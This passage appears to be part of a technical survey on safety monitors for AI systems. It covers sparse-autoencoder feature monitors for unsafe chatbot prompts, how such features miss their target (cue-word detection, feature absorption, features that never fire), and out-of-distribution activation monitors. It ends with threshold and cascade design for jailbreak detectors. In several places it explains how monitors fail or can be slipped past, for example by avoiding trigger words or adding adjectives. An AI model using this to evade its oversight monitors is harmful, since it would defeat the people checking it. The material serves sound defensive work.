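NExT-Guard's lead on replies comes almost entirely from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best rival scored 63.7. On the other two datasets, it averaged about 82, while the model whose features it reads averaged about 85 when used normally. One possible reason for the gap on SafeRLHF is that NExT-Guard takes its weights from the training portions of public safety datasets, so it may pick up their definitions of "unsafe", while its rivals use their own developers' definitions. The lead on prompts is smaller but more evenly spread across datasets.

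People marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies, and NExT-Guard tended to stop near that token. Two competing token-by-token methods often stopped much earlier, before anything unsafe had appeared.

The comparison lacks a linear probe fitted to the same activations with the same conversation-level verdicts. Such probes have done well elsewhere, so the results don't show that NExT-Guard needs a dictionary. NExT-Guard is also less ready-made than the label "training-free" suggests. The abstract describes using public dictionaries, but the researchers trained one on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen for the main experiments.

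### Filtering out uninformative features

Some features separate two sets of text because of boilerplate. In their work on *LLMSymGuard* (later renamed ConceptGuard), Aswal and Hudelot (2025) found a feature that fired on the word "here". All of their prompts began with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", so the feature fired constantly and was uninformative.

One method starts with a dictionary of 8,192 features, trained on activations from the first block of Llama 3.2 1B using 1,500 harmful prompts. It first discards features whose average value over all tokens is 0.005 or less, which left 473. For each remaining feature, it collects the 100 tokens on which the feature fired most strongly and measures how varied and how long they are, and how many are stopwords such as "the" and "of". The features fell into two clusters on these measures. Given the same tokens, GPT-4.1 labelled 339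 features as junk and 134 as rich, meaning that the rich features responded to meaningful words. ConceptGuard uses a simpler version, which filters features by the share of junk among their top tokens, then by the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, and trains a linear classifier on the remaining features.

The filter takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to name the features, but the cut-off on average value is risky. A feature that reaches 5 on one token in 2,000 averages 0.0025, so the filter would discard it as dead, even though it might be an excellent detector of something rare.

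The filter also never compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so a rich feature may respond to words that are just as common in innocent requests. That probably contributed to the original system's high error rates. Its best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight rich features fired strongly on the same token. On 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, this rule caught 79% of the harmful ones and blocked 22% of the harmless ones. A rule that blocked whenever any rich feature fired strongly caught 93% but also blocked 91% of the harmless prompts. A filter like this makes more sense for cleaning up a list of features already chosen by comparing safe and unsafe text.

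Many features that fire very often carry real information, so frequent firing alone is not a good reason to discard a feature. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, and others track its part of speech or how uncertain the model is about the next word. A feature that tracks position could get a high s_j only because the unsafe conversations in the sample are longer, so an operator should match the safe and unsafe conversations for length before drawing conclusions about the feature.

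Some of these frequent features don't appear to have a fixed meaning. For example, indices 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along this direction, a language-model judge could usually tell which topic the output had moved towards if it was shown examples from the same passage, but it rated 71% of cases unclear when the examples came from other passages. No description of such an index would hold for every input, and its behaviour on a calibration set may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

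### Ruling out luck

In a large dictionary, many features can pass a test by chance. If 16,384 features were all unrelated to the target, a test that wrongly passes 1% of irrelevant features would still pass about 164 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a remedy that uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features with the same correlations among themselves but no information about the target. A real feature is kept only if it is more strongly associated with the target than the copies are.

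A simpler check is to shuffle the safe and unsafe labels and run the selection again. Shuffling breaks any real link between the features and the labels, so the highest scores from several shuffles show how high a feature can score by chance.

Neither check shows that the dictionary has learned any meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a given index stands for something in the model. The paper recommends comparing a trained dictionary with one with random directions, and an operator can do the same with a monitor. If 32 features from a random dictionary work as well as 32 from the trained one, training the dictionary has added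 nothing useful.

### Features that respond to a few words

A feature can survive all of these checks and still detect only a few words that happen to accompany the target. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on features that supposedly detect reasoning. Their selection method was almost the same as NExT-Guard's. They took each feature's highest value in each text, compared texts that contained step-by-step reasoning with texts that didn't, and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference. (Their version, Cohen's d, divides by a pooled standard deviation instead of the sum of the two, so with equal groups and equal deviations it is twice s_j.)

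Researchers tested whether features detected reasoning by finding the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserting a few of those tokens into text without any reasoning. Adding a word such as "wait" or "therefore" should have little effect on a feature that detects reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features fired after such insertions.

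The researchers then had a language model try to make the remaining features fail. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and it reworded reasoning that had activated the feature so that the text kept its meaning but no longer activated it. No feature passed every test.

Ma and colleagues think that the sparsity penalty encourages features to detect cue words rather than the reasoning they accompany. Suppose a passage of reasoning always contains a cue word, which contributes 2 along a single direction. The reasoning also has a total strength (Euclidean norm) of 2, but it varies from passage to passage and is spread over 100 directions, with 0.2 on each. In their simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every entry and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.5, the cue keeps 1.5 and the reasoning disappears. Real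 dictionaries train in a messier way, but the example shows why a diffuse concept may end up without a feature of its own while a word that accompanies it gets one.

A feature that responds to a few words may be fine for finding email addresses, but it is a poor detector of harmful intent, because it can miss attackers who avoid those words and flag innocent users who type them. Fang and colleagues show selected examples in which NExT-Guard's features fire mostly on the dangerous part of a text. Inserting trigger words into many harmless texts would be a much tougher test.

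### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to fire when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2 2B dictionaries for features that detect a word's first letter. In one dictionary at layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

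The model still represented "short" as starting with S, and index 1085 carried that information. When the researchers set index 1085 to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Zeroing it had no significant effect if they first removed the part that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

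Training favours absorption because it makes the vector sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, and the dictionary's decoder directions all have length 1. If the penalty is the total size of the feature values, using two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two can rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The general feature then has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would count the S twice. Under a TopK rule, the single feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

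Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial properties. When the properties occurred independently, the dictionary learned all four perfectly. When one property occurred only alongside another, the feature for the broader property did not fire whenever both were present. The researchers then tested hundreds of real dictionaries and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those in which the broader property's feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

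The gaps are hard to predict from the outside. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have features of their own. A monitor that used this feature to find numbers in financial documents would miss many of the most important ones. Selecting features by s_j makes this worse. If a specific feature fires in place of the general one in 2% of the unsafe conversations, its weight is about 0.14, so it probably won't be selected. The general feature is selected, but it doesn't fire on those conversations.

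A linear probe can help to find cases that the chosen features miss. The operator fits a probe for the target, collects the cases that only the probe catches, and looks for other features that fire on them. Chanin and colleagues confirmed each case by setting features to zero, which didn't work in the last third or so of the model's layers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version of the test, by Karvonen and colleagues, that works at any depth. This version checks whether the other feature points in a similar direction to the probe and contributes substantially to the probe's score.

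*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a prompt can switch off features that were active without it. Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern, which suggests that absorption isn't the main cause. Nobody has fully explained the effect yet, but an operator can check for it by adding a few harmless adjectives to the test cases and seeing whether the alarm still goes off.

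### Features that match a concept but never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) investigates a more extreme failure, in which a feature seems to represent a concept but never fires for it. Researchers often match a feature to a concept by finding the decoder column closest to the concept's direction and accepting the match if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is high enough. They usually ignore the sign, so an exactly opposite direction also counts as a perfect match. This method examines only the decoder, which rebuilds activations, but the encoder determines whether a feature fires.

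Bal, an independent researcher, used a toy network in which the right answers are known. The network compresses 32 properties into 8 numbers, and after training it kept only the 22 most important. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 features on its activations, a good one with 4 active features per input and a deliberately degraded one with 13. Bal then ran three tests on each of the 22 properties and its best-matching feature.

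The firing screen presents a property alone in 500 inputs and counts how often the matched feature fires. Bal calls the feature causally inert if it never fires. The screen takes almost no compute because it needs only one run of the encoder over a batch of inputs.

The ablation test sets the feature to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the change in the network's output. If the output for the matched property falls by 0.5 while the other outputs move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 0.5/0.005 = 100. A value near 1 means that removing the feature affects the matched property about as much as the others. An inert feature scores 0 because it is already zero and removing it changes nothing.

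The steering test instead uses inputs without the property. It forces the feature to a fixed value and compares the rise in the matching output with the changes elsewhere.

| Dictionary | Run | Causally inert |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, degraded | First | 17 of 22 matched features |
| Toy, degraded | Repeat on Linux | 3 of the 18 with a cosine of at least 0.90 |
| Toy, degraded | Repeat on Windows | 4 of the 19 with a cosine of at least 0.90 |
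| Toy, good | First and repeat | 2 of 22 |
| GPT-2 small, one layer | Single run | 1 of the 7 with a cosine of at least 0.50 |

The figure of 17 out of 22 (77%) covers all of the matched pairs, although Bal describes it in the abstract as the share of features that had passed the usual cosine threshold of 0.90. In the original experiments, only about 11% of properties passed that threshold with this type of dictionary, so most of the 17 were poor matches to begin with. When Bal retrained everything with stricter control over random variation, 18 pairs passed and 3 of them were inert. The repeat is the better guide to how often a seemingly good match fails.

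The result for the good dictionary is more surprising because its two inert features had cosines above 0.999 in both runs. This shows that a feature can match almost perfectly in direction and still never fire.

For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, then estimated the concept's direction in GPT-2 small from the difference in average activations. Only 7 concepts matched a feature above the lower threshold of 0.50. One of the seven features was inert, but with so small a sample the true rate could be below 1% or above 50%. Bal also read only the last token of each prompt, so a feature that fired only on earlier tokens would count as inert. The features that did fire were not very specific. The median ablation score for the seven was 1.63, compared with 134 for the good toy dictionary. One feature, index 14149,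 was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

Inert features are mainly a danger to an operator who picks a feature because its direction resembles a probe's or because a public website gives it a suitable label. NExT-Guard's procedure can't select one, because a feature that never fires on the unsafe sample averages zero there, so its s_j can't be positive.

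### Why a feature can steer but not monitor

The two inert features in the good dictionary scored 0 on ablation but had some of the highest steering scores in the audit, because two properties shared one direction with opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in their toy models.

Suppose the network represents "hot" as (1, 0) and "cold" as (−1, 0), and the dictionary learns one feature instead of two, with the encoder row (1, 0) and the decoder column (1, 0). For "hot", the encoder computes 1 and the feature fires. For "cold", it computes −1, which ReLU replaces with zero, so a monitor that reads the feature will never detect "cold". But if an engineer forces the feature to −1, a value that ReLU never outputs, the decoder outputs (−1, 0), which is "cold".

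In Bal's good dictionary, the feature at index 78 was the best match for both property 1 and property 8, but it fired on every example of property 1 and none of property 8. Forcing it to a negative value raised the output for property 8 with a specificity of 310. More training wouldn't fix this, because the dictionary has learned the shared direction correctly. The same geometry explained every inert feature in the repeat on Linux.

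Real dictionaries may handle opposites better. Sun and colleagues found that frequently firing features in dictionaries for Gemma and GPT-2 tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each feature in a pair has its own index, so a monitor can detect both "hot" and "cold" by reading both indices. It isn't clear how often rarely firing features, which most monitors use, form such pairs.

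The example also shows why evidence about steering doesn't carry over to monitoring. Even if turning up a feature makes the model talk about fraud, the feature may not fire when a user attempts fraud.

### A feature that changed with the software

Bal's repeat gave 3 inert features on Linux and 4 on Windows, with the same code, random seed and version of PyTorch, the library that ran the network. The extra feature had a cosine of 0.924, and its value was very close to the cut-off for the top 13. PyTorch is compiled separately for Windows and Linux, and the two builds round some results differently in the last digit, which was enough to move the feature across the cut-off. Most of the other measurements agreed to four decimal places.

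If a TopK rule has one place left for two features with values of 0.70000001 and 0.70000000, a rounding error can change which one is kept and which is set to zero. A gate that relies on such a feature could block a request on one server and allow it on another. Bal saw this with just one feature in the degraded dictionary and none in the good one, so it is probably rare, but it is still worth running the final tests on the same software as the live system.

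Bal concludes from the audit that operators should use sparse features only to route cases to closer review, in addition to filters on the model's output, and should never let raw feature values, or their absence, trigger an automatic action. Bal also recommends that operators test each feature for its intended use, whether monitoring or steering, and record exactly which versions of the model and dictionary they tested. They should repeat the tests whenever they retrain the dictionary, because a new training seed alone can change the features.

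The advice on testing and versions is sound. The ban on automatic action goes further than the evidence. It relies on the 77% figure and on toy models, and a weighted sum of 32 features shown to fire on the target is less fragile than a single index matched by direction. The warning about absence is easier to defend, because absorption and shared directions can both stop a feature from firing while its concept is present. A gate should therefore never treat an inactive feature as proof that a request is safe.

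### Tests in order

The cheap tests come first, so that the expensive ones have fewer features to cover.

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts, for selecting features, setting the threshold and final testing. Make the target and harmless examples similar in length, format and language.
2. Rank the features on the selection part, then repeat the ranking with shuffled labels at least 20 times. Drop any feature that doesn't beat the best shuffled scores.
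3. Run the firing screen on target examples that played no part in the ranking. Record how often each feature fires on harmless examples too, since one that fires on everything also passes the screen.
4. Read the tokens on which each remaining feature fires most strongly. This takes a few minutes per feature and catches boilerplate such as "here" without requiring a full description.
5. Insert those tokens into harmless texts, singly and in short phrases. If the alarm sounds, the monitor is detecting words.
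6. Reword the target examples without changing their meaning, and add a few adjectives. Count how many alarms disappear.
7. Fit a linear probe on the same activations and collect the target cases that it catches and the features miss. Add any feature that fires consistently on these cases, then repeat the earlier tests for it.
8. Set each feature to zero and measure the effect on the model's output for the target and for unrelated subjects. A feature can be a useful warning sign without passing this test, but a specific effect makes it less likely that the link is an accident of the sample.
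9. Run the steering test only if the system will change the feature's value to alter the model's behaviour.
10. Test the complete monitor once on the untouched examples, on the production software, next to the linear probe and a monitor built from a random dictionary. If the probe does better, use the probe.

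## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs by their activation patterns

Most of the monitors described so far need labelled examples of what they should catch, such as unsafe conversations or personal data. Developers can't collect such examples for problems they haven't anticipated. Another kind of monitor needs only ordinary data. It records how a network's units behave on the training data and flags new inputs that make them behave differently. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and have developed it mainly for image classifiers, often for use in self-driving cars.

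A classifier outputs a probability for each class, but flagging inputs whose highest probability is low can miss unfamiliar ones, because networks often give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), demonstrates this with a network trained on handwritten digits. When shown 10,000 pictures of clothes, the network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability above 0.95.

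### Recording which neurons are on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, read a layer near the output instead, where neurons tend to respond to high-level properties of the image. The layer uses ReLU, so each neuron either has a positive value (on) or is zero (off). One bit per neuron is enough to record this. They build the monitor after the network has finished training:

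1. Run all the training images through the network again.
2. Ignore the images that the network misclassifies.
3. Add the on/off pattern of each remaining image to a set for its class.
4. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance, and the chosen limit is the tolerance.

When a new image arrives, the monitor looks for its activation pattern in the set for the class the network predicted, and warns if it isn't there. For example, if the network labels a scooter as a car and no training car produced a similar pattern, the monitor warns that the training data doesn't support the label.

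Suppose a monitor reads six neurons, and the training images of stop signs produced three patterns: A = 110010, B = 110011 and C = 100110. The network then labels four new images as stop signs.

| New pattern | Bits that differ from A, B, C | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110010 | 0, 1, 2 | Silent | Silent |
| 110110 | 1, 2, 1 | Warning | Silent |
| 111110 | 2, 3, 2 | Warning | Warning |
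| 001101 | 6, 5, 4 | Warning | Warning |

Six neurons have 64 possible on/off patterns. The monitor accepts 3 of them at tolerance 0, 17 at tolerance 1 and 41 at tolerance 2, so each increase in tolerance makes it much less selective.

With 40 neurons, a list of all accepted patterns could become enormous. Cheng and his co-authors store the set as a binary decision diagram, which checks one neuron at a time and merges branches that continue the same way. In the example without tolerance, the diagram rejects a pattern immediately if neuron 1 is off. If it is on, neuron 2 determines which values the remaining neurons must have. A and B differ only in neuron 6, so once the first five neurons match theirs, the diagram accepts the pattern without checking the sixth. A lookup takes at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

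Tolerance is also easy to add to a diagram. To allow one differing bit in the pattern 001, the program stores −01, 0−1 and 00−, where the dash matches either 0 or 1.

These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the program monitors only the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class. If the layer comes right before the output, these are the neurons with the largest weights to that class.

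### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The last column of the table can be calculated from this error rate and the two columns before it.

| Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misread | Misread images that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
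| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A looser set raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. At tolerance 2, about two-thirds of the warnings were for digits that the network had classified correctly, while 84% of the misclassified digits caused no warning. Unusual handwriting can produce a new pattern even when the network classifies the digit correctly. A badly written 4 can also look so much like a 9 that it produces an ordinary pattern for a 9.

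On German traffic signs, where the team monitored only the stop-sign class, loosening the set of accepted patterns did less harm. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.9% to 4.6% and raised the share of warnings that coincided with errors from 10% to 55%. The published percentages fit a sample of about 240 images, which would mean that false alarms fell from 71 to 5 while errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. These counts are too small to show how well the monitor would work on other signs.

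The team recommends using labelled validation images to set the tolerance, raising it until most warnings coincide with mistakes. This makes the monitor better at detecting errors, but doesn't test whether it detects new kinds of input, because validation images come from the same source as the training data.

A warning guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within the tolerance. The team argues that this guarantee should make the monitor easier to certify for safety than a purely statistical one. But it doesn't establish whether the network's answer is right, and the absence of a warning guarantees nothing about the input or the answer. A sudden rise in warnings may still alert developers that the inputs have changed and the network needs an update.

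### Later variants

Like a binarised feature, an on/off bit discards the strength of the activation, and it can flip when the neuron's activation is close to zero. One remedy is to record the indices of the most active neurons instead. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) lists this approach among the earlier methods. If six neurons have the values 0.1, 3.2, 0, 2.5, 0.2 and 1.9, the on/off pattern is 110111 and the three most active neurons are 2, 4 and 6. If neurons 1 and 5 then drop to zero, two bits of the pattern change, but the top three neurons stay the same.

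A TopK dictionary produces a list like this automatically, but the lists vary too much to serve as signatures. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a dictionary on an image classifier and kept 32 features per image. Two images of the same class shared only about 5 of their 32 features, or about 0.09 of all the features that fired on either image. A monitor that looked for a stored list would raise an alarm on nearly every input. Averages over many images are more stable, so Shin and Kim use the 16 features with the highest average value for each class.

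**Boxes.** A monitor can also keep information about activation strength by recording each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data and warning if a new value falls outside that range. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. *Outside the Box* (2019), by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, found that this method was effective and needed little computation on common image benchmarks.

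A single box can include a lot of empty space. If half of a class's training images have the values (1, 9) on two neurons and the other half have (9, 1), the box also accepts (9, 9), which is unlike any of them. The usual solution is to group similar images first and give each group its own box.

Large layers also tend to cause false alarms, because some neuron is often slightly out of range. If each of 40 neurons strays outside its range on 0.5% of ordinary images, independently of the others, then 18% of ordinary images will trigger an alarm. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method by Hashemi and others that tolerates a fixed number of violations. Allowing two in this example would reduce false alarms to about 0.1% of ordinary images.

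Boxes can also help prove that a network is safe. Checking every possible image is usually infeasible, but engineers can try to prove that no combination of values inside the box leads the remaining layers to a dangerous output. The monitor then checks at run time that the values are inside the box.

**Distances and new labels.** Lukina and her co-authors replaced the box, which gives only a yes or a no and never changes, with a distance that a person can help to adjust. For each neuron, they divide the difference between the new value and the group's centre by the group's radius. The largest result is the distance. With a centre of (4, 2) and radii of 2 and 0.5, the point (5, 3) is 0.5 radii away on the first neuron and 2 on the second, so its distance is 2. The monitor initially warns at any distance above 1.

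After each warning, a person supplies the correct label. If too many warnings for a class are false, the program raises the threshold for that class. When enough examples of a new class accumulate, the program retrains the network to recognise it.

The tests used five image datasets and networks initially trained on about half of the classes. On handwritten digits, 81% of the new monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 60% of warnings based on boxes and 71% of those based on low output probabilities. The new monitor had the highest share of correct warnings on four datasets, but both rivals did better on traffic signs. These percentages depend on how common new classes were in the tests. Random warnings were correct 48% of the time on digits, and a live system that rarely receives images of new classes would have a much larger share of false alarms. The method also needs someone to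 label the flagged images, up to 3,000 in the digit experiment.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses false alarms on a small vehicle on a laboratory track. Slight changes in lighting during the day produced new activation patterns, which triggered alarms even though nothing unusual was happening.

Cheng solves this by calculating, for each training image, the range of values that each neuron could take if the input (or an earlier layer) changed by up to a chosen amount. Suppose a neuron computes x − y, with x = 2 and y = 1.7, and each can change by 0.2. The neuron's value is 0.3, but it could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, so the monitor accepts the neuron being either on or off. If the whole range had been above zero, the monitor would have required the neuron to be on. As a result, an input within the chosen amount of any training example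 never causes a warning.

The standard monitor had a false positive rate of 0.62% at its best setting, and the robust version cut this to 0.125% while detecting about as many of the unusual scenes, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. At ten images per second, this increases the average time between false alarms from 16 seconds to 80, which is still far too short for a car that brakes at every alarm. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned about anything.

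The same paper allows two bits per neuron, which divides the neuron's values into four ranges instead of two. This keeps more information about activation strength but makes the Hamming distance misleading, because the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, as do the extremes 00 and 11.

### Results on current benchmarks

The early monitors worked on small networks and easy tests. The tutorial acknowledges that its own demonstration, telling digits from clothes, is a poor guide to performance on the road, and that the field has no rigorous method for designing and validating such monitors. It also describes a 2023 system by Olber and others that removes one obstacle by replacing the decision diagram with plain arrays of bits and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor.

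Researchers now mostly use the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Its largest test uses classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. The "near" test sets contain images that resemble those classes but don't belong to them, while the "far" sets contain more obviously different images, such as close-ups of textures. The table gives the average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images on a transformer (ViT-B/16) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50).

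| Method | Transformer, near | Transformer, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Distance from class averages (RMDS) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Rescaled activations (SCALE) | – | – | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Boxes | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Sparse features, one layer | 0.79 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Sparse features, several layers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
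| Sparse-feature directions added to a distance method | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The boxes derive directly from the early monitors. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group the training images of each class and build a box for each group. In fully connected networks, they group images by comparing on/off patterns, as in the 2018 work. For a new image, they count how many values fall outside the closest box for each class, then add up the counts, weighted by the network's class probabilities. If an image has 2 values outside the closest box for a class with probability 0.7, and 10 for a class with probability 0.3, its score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4.

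This weighting made little difference with ten classes but helped a lot on ImageNet, where the network's top prediction is more often doubtful. Boxes are the best method in the table for near images on the transformer, but SCALE does better on ResNet-50. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that no method is best on every dataset and network.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) introduced the multi-layer sparse-feature method. The method uses cosine similarity to compare an image's feature values with the average for its predicted class at several layers, then averages the results. Earlier layers were better at separating textures and corrupted photographs from normal ones, which helps explain the high score for far images on the transformer. On ResNet-50, the method did worse on near images than using the highest output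 probability.

### Why similar images are hard to reject

Near images are difficult because they activate much the same units as familiar ones. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026), the source of the single-layer result, reports on photographs from outside ImageNet that a classifier had labelled as plant pots. The main features of an unrelated class, rosehips, barely fired on these photographs. Those of the plant-pot class did fire, but more weakly than on real plant pots. A monitor that records only which features fire would miss much of this difference.

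Oh and her co-authors measure what share of an image's total activation comes from each of the main features of its predicted class. If three features normally have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, an image with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% looks suspicious. But shares don't reflect how strongly the features fire overall. If all three features fire at half their usual strength, their shares are still normal, so the image gets a perfect score.

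With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this method let through 25% of the far images and 65% of the near ones. It had the lowest average miss rate of the 13 methods compared, so the field is far from reliably rejecting everything unfamiliar.

Images that differ slightly from the training data may need a different detection signal from images that differ greatly. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits activations into a part that strongly affects the classifier's output and a part that hardly affects it. The second part was better for detecting large differences, perhaps because training the classifier had barely changed it. For small differences, methods that reshape the activations did better when they used only the first part.

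Shin and Kim add a specialised score to an existing detector to handle near images. The score measures how unusual an image's raw activations are along the decoder directions of the 16 features chosen for the predicted class. Adding it improved the average AUROC for near images in all 126 combinations of detector and network that they tried, but sometimes lowered AUROC slightly for far images.

Sixteen randomly chosen features gave essentially no improvement, so the choice of features matters. The benefit of using the dictionary is less clear. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which a class's activations vary most, did slightly better than the dictionary on two of the three main networks and worse on ResNet-50. The dictionary was more consistent across all seven networks, but its advantage over a simpler method was again modest.

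### Applying the method to language models

These benchmark results all come from images, and Karmacharya and colleagues list language models as future work. Most of the methods compare an input with the normal pattern for its predicted class. A moderation model that sorts text into fixed categories has such classes, so it would be a natural place to start. A chatbot has no such classes, so its operator would have to group ordinary conversations by topic or task, or use one very broad set of patterns for all of them. Users also constantly bring up harmless new subjects, so an alarm for unfamiliar activations would probably be a weaker sign of danger in a chatbot than in a car.

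## Setting thresholds to block, escalate or route requests

The simplest gate blocks every request that scores above a threshold and allows the rest. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

Google's team made this decision explicitly for its probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* explains, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the false negative rate a weight of 5. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. Invented figures for four thresholds show the effect:

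| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks missed | Error with equal weights | Error with weights 50 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.5% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 13% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0.05% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

With equal weights, the best threshold is 0.50. With Google's weights, it is 0.90, which misses more than twice as many attacks but flags a twentieth as many ordinary requests.

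Google weights the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the false negative rate, but because attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for far more than a single false alarm. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, one extra percentage point of false positives means about 10,000 more false alarms, while ten extra points of false negatives mean 10 more missed attacks. These two changes are weighted equally, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

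If a score is the true probability p that a request is harmful, the threshold follows directly from this ratio. Allowing the request has an expected loss of 1,000 × p and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so blocking is better when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Most monitors' scores overstate the probability that a request is harmful, because developers train them on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests might give a request a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%.

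An operator who can't estimate the harm from a missed attack can start from the number of false alarms that users will tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's jailbreak detectors by setting each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. With 100,000 such conversations, the operator would set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. A small sample isn't enough, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

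### Adding a second threshold

A gate can use two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the difficult cases in between to a slower, more accurate check. Engineers call this a cascade, and Google built one for Gemini.

An operator can set both thresholds by comparing the average costs of allowing, blocking and checking a request. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 dollar, a missed attack costs 1,000 dollars, and the second check costs 0.01 dollars and never errs. If p is the probability that a request is an attack, allowing it costs 1,000 × p dollars on average, blocking it costs 1 − p dollars, and checking it costs 0.01 dollars. Checking is cheapest when p is between 0.00001 and 0.99. A real check makes mistakes, which narrows this range, but the range usually stays wide when the check costs much less than either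 error.

Some cascades have no upper threshold and send every request that scores above the lower one to the second stage. This adds little work for the second stage if few requests score very high, and it protects users when the first-stage monitor wrongly gives a request a very high score.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges (each a user's message and the model's reply) are harmful. A first stage detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 + 49,995 = 50,090 exchanges, of which only 0.19% are harmful. A second stage examines the flagged exchanges, detecting 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

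| System | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Second stage alone, on all traffic | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
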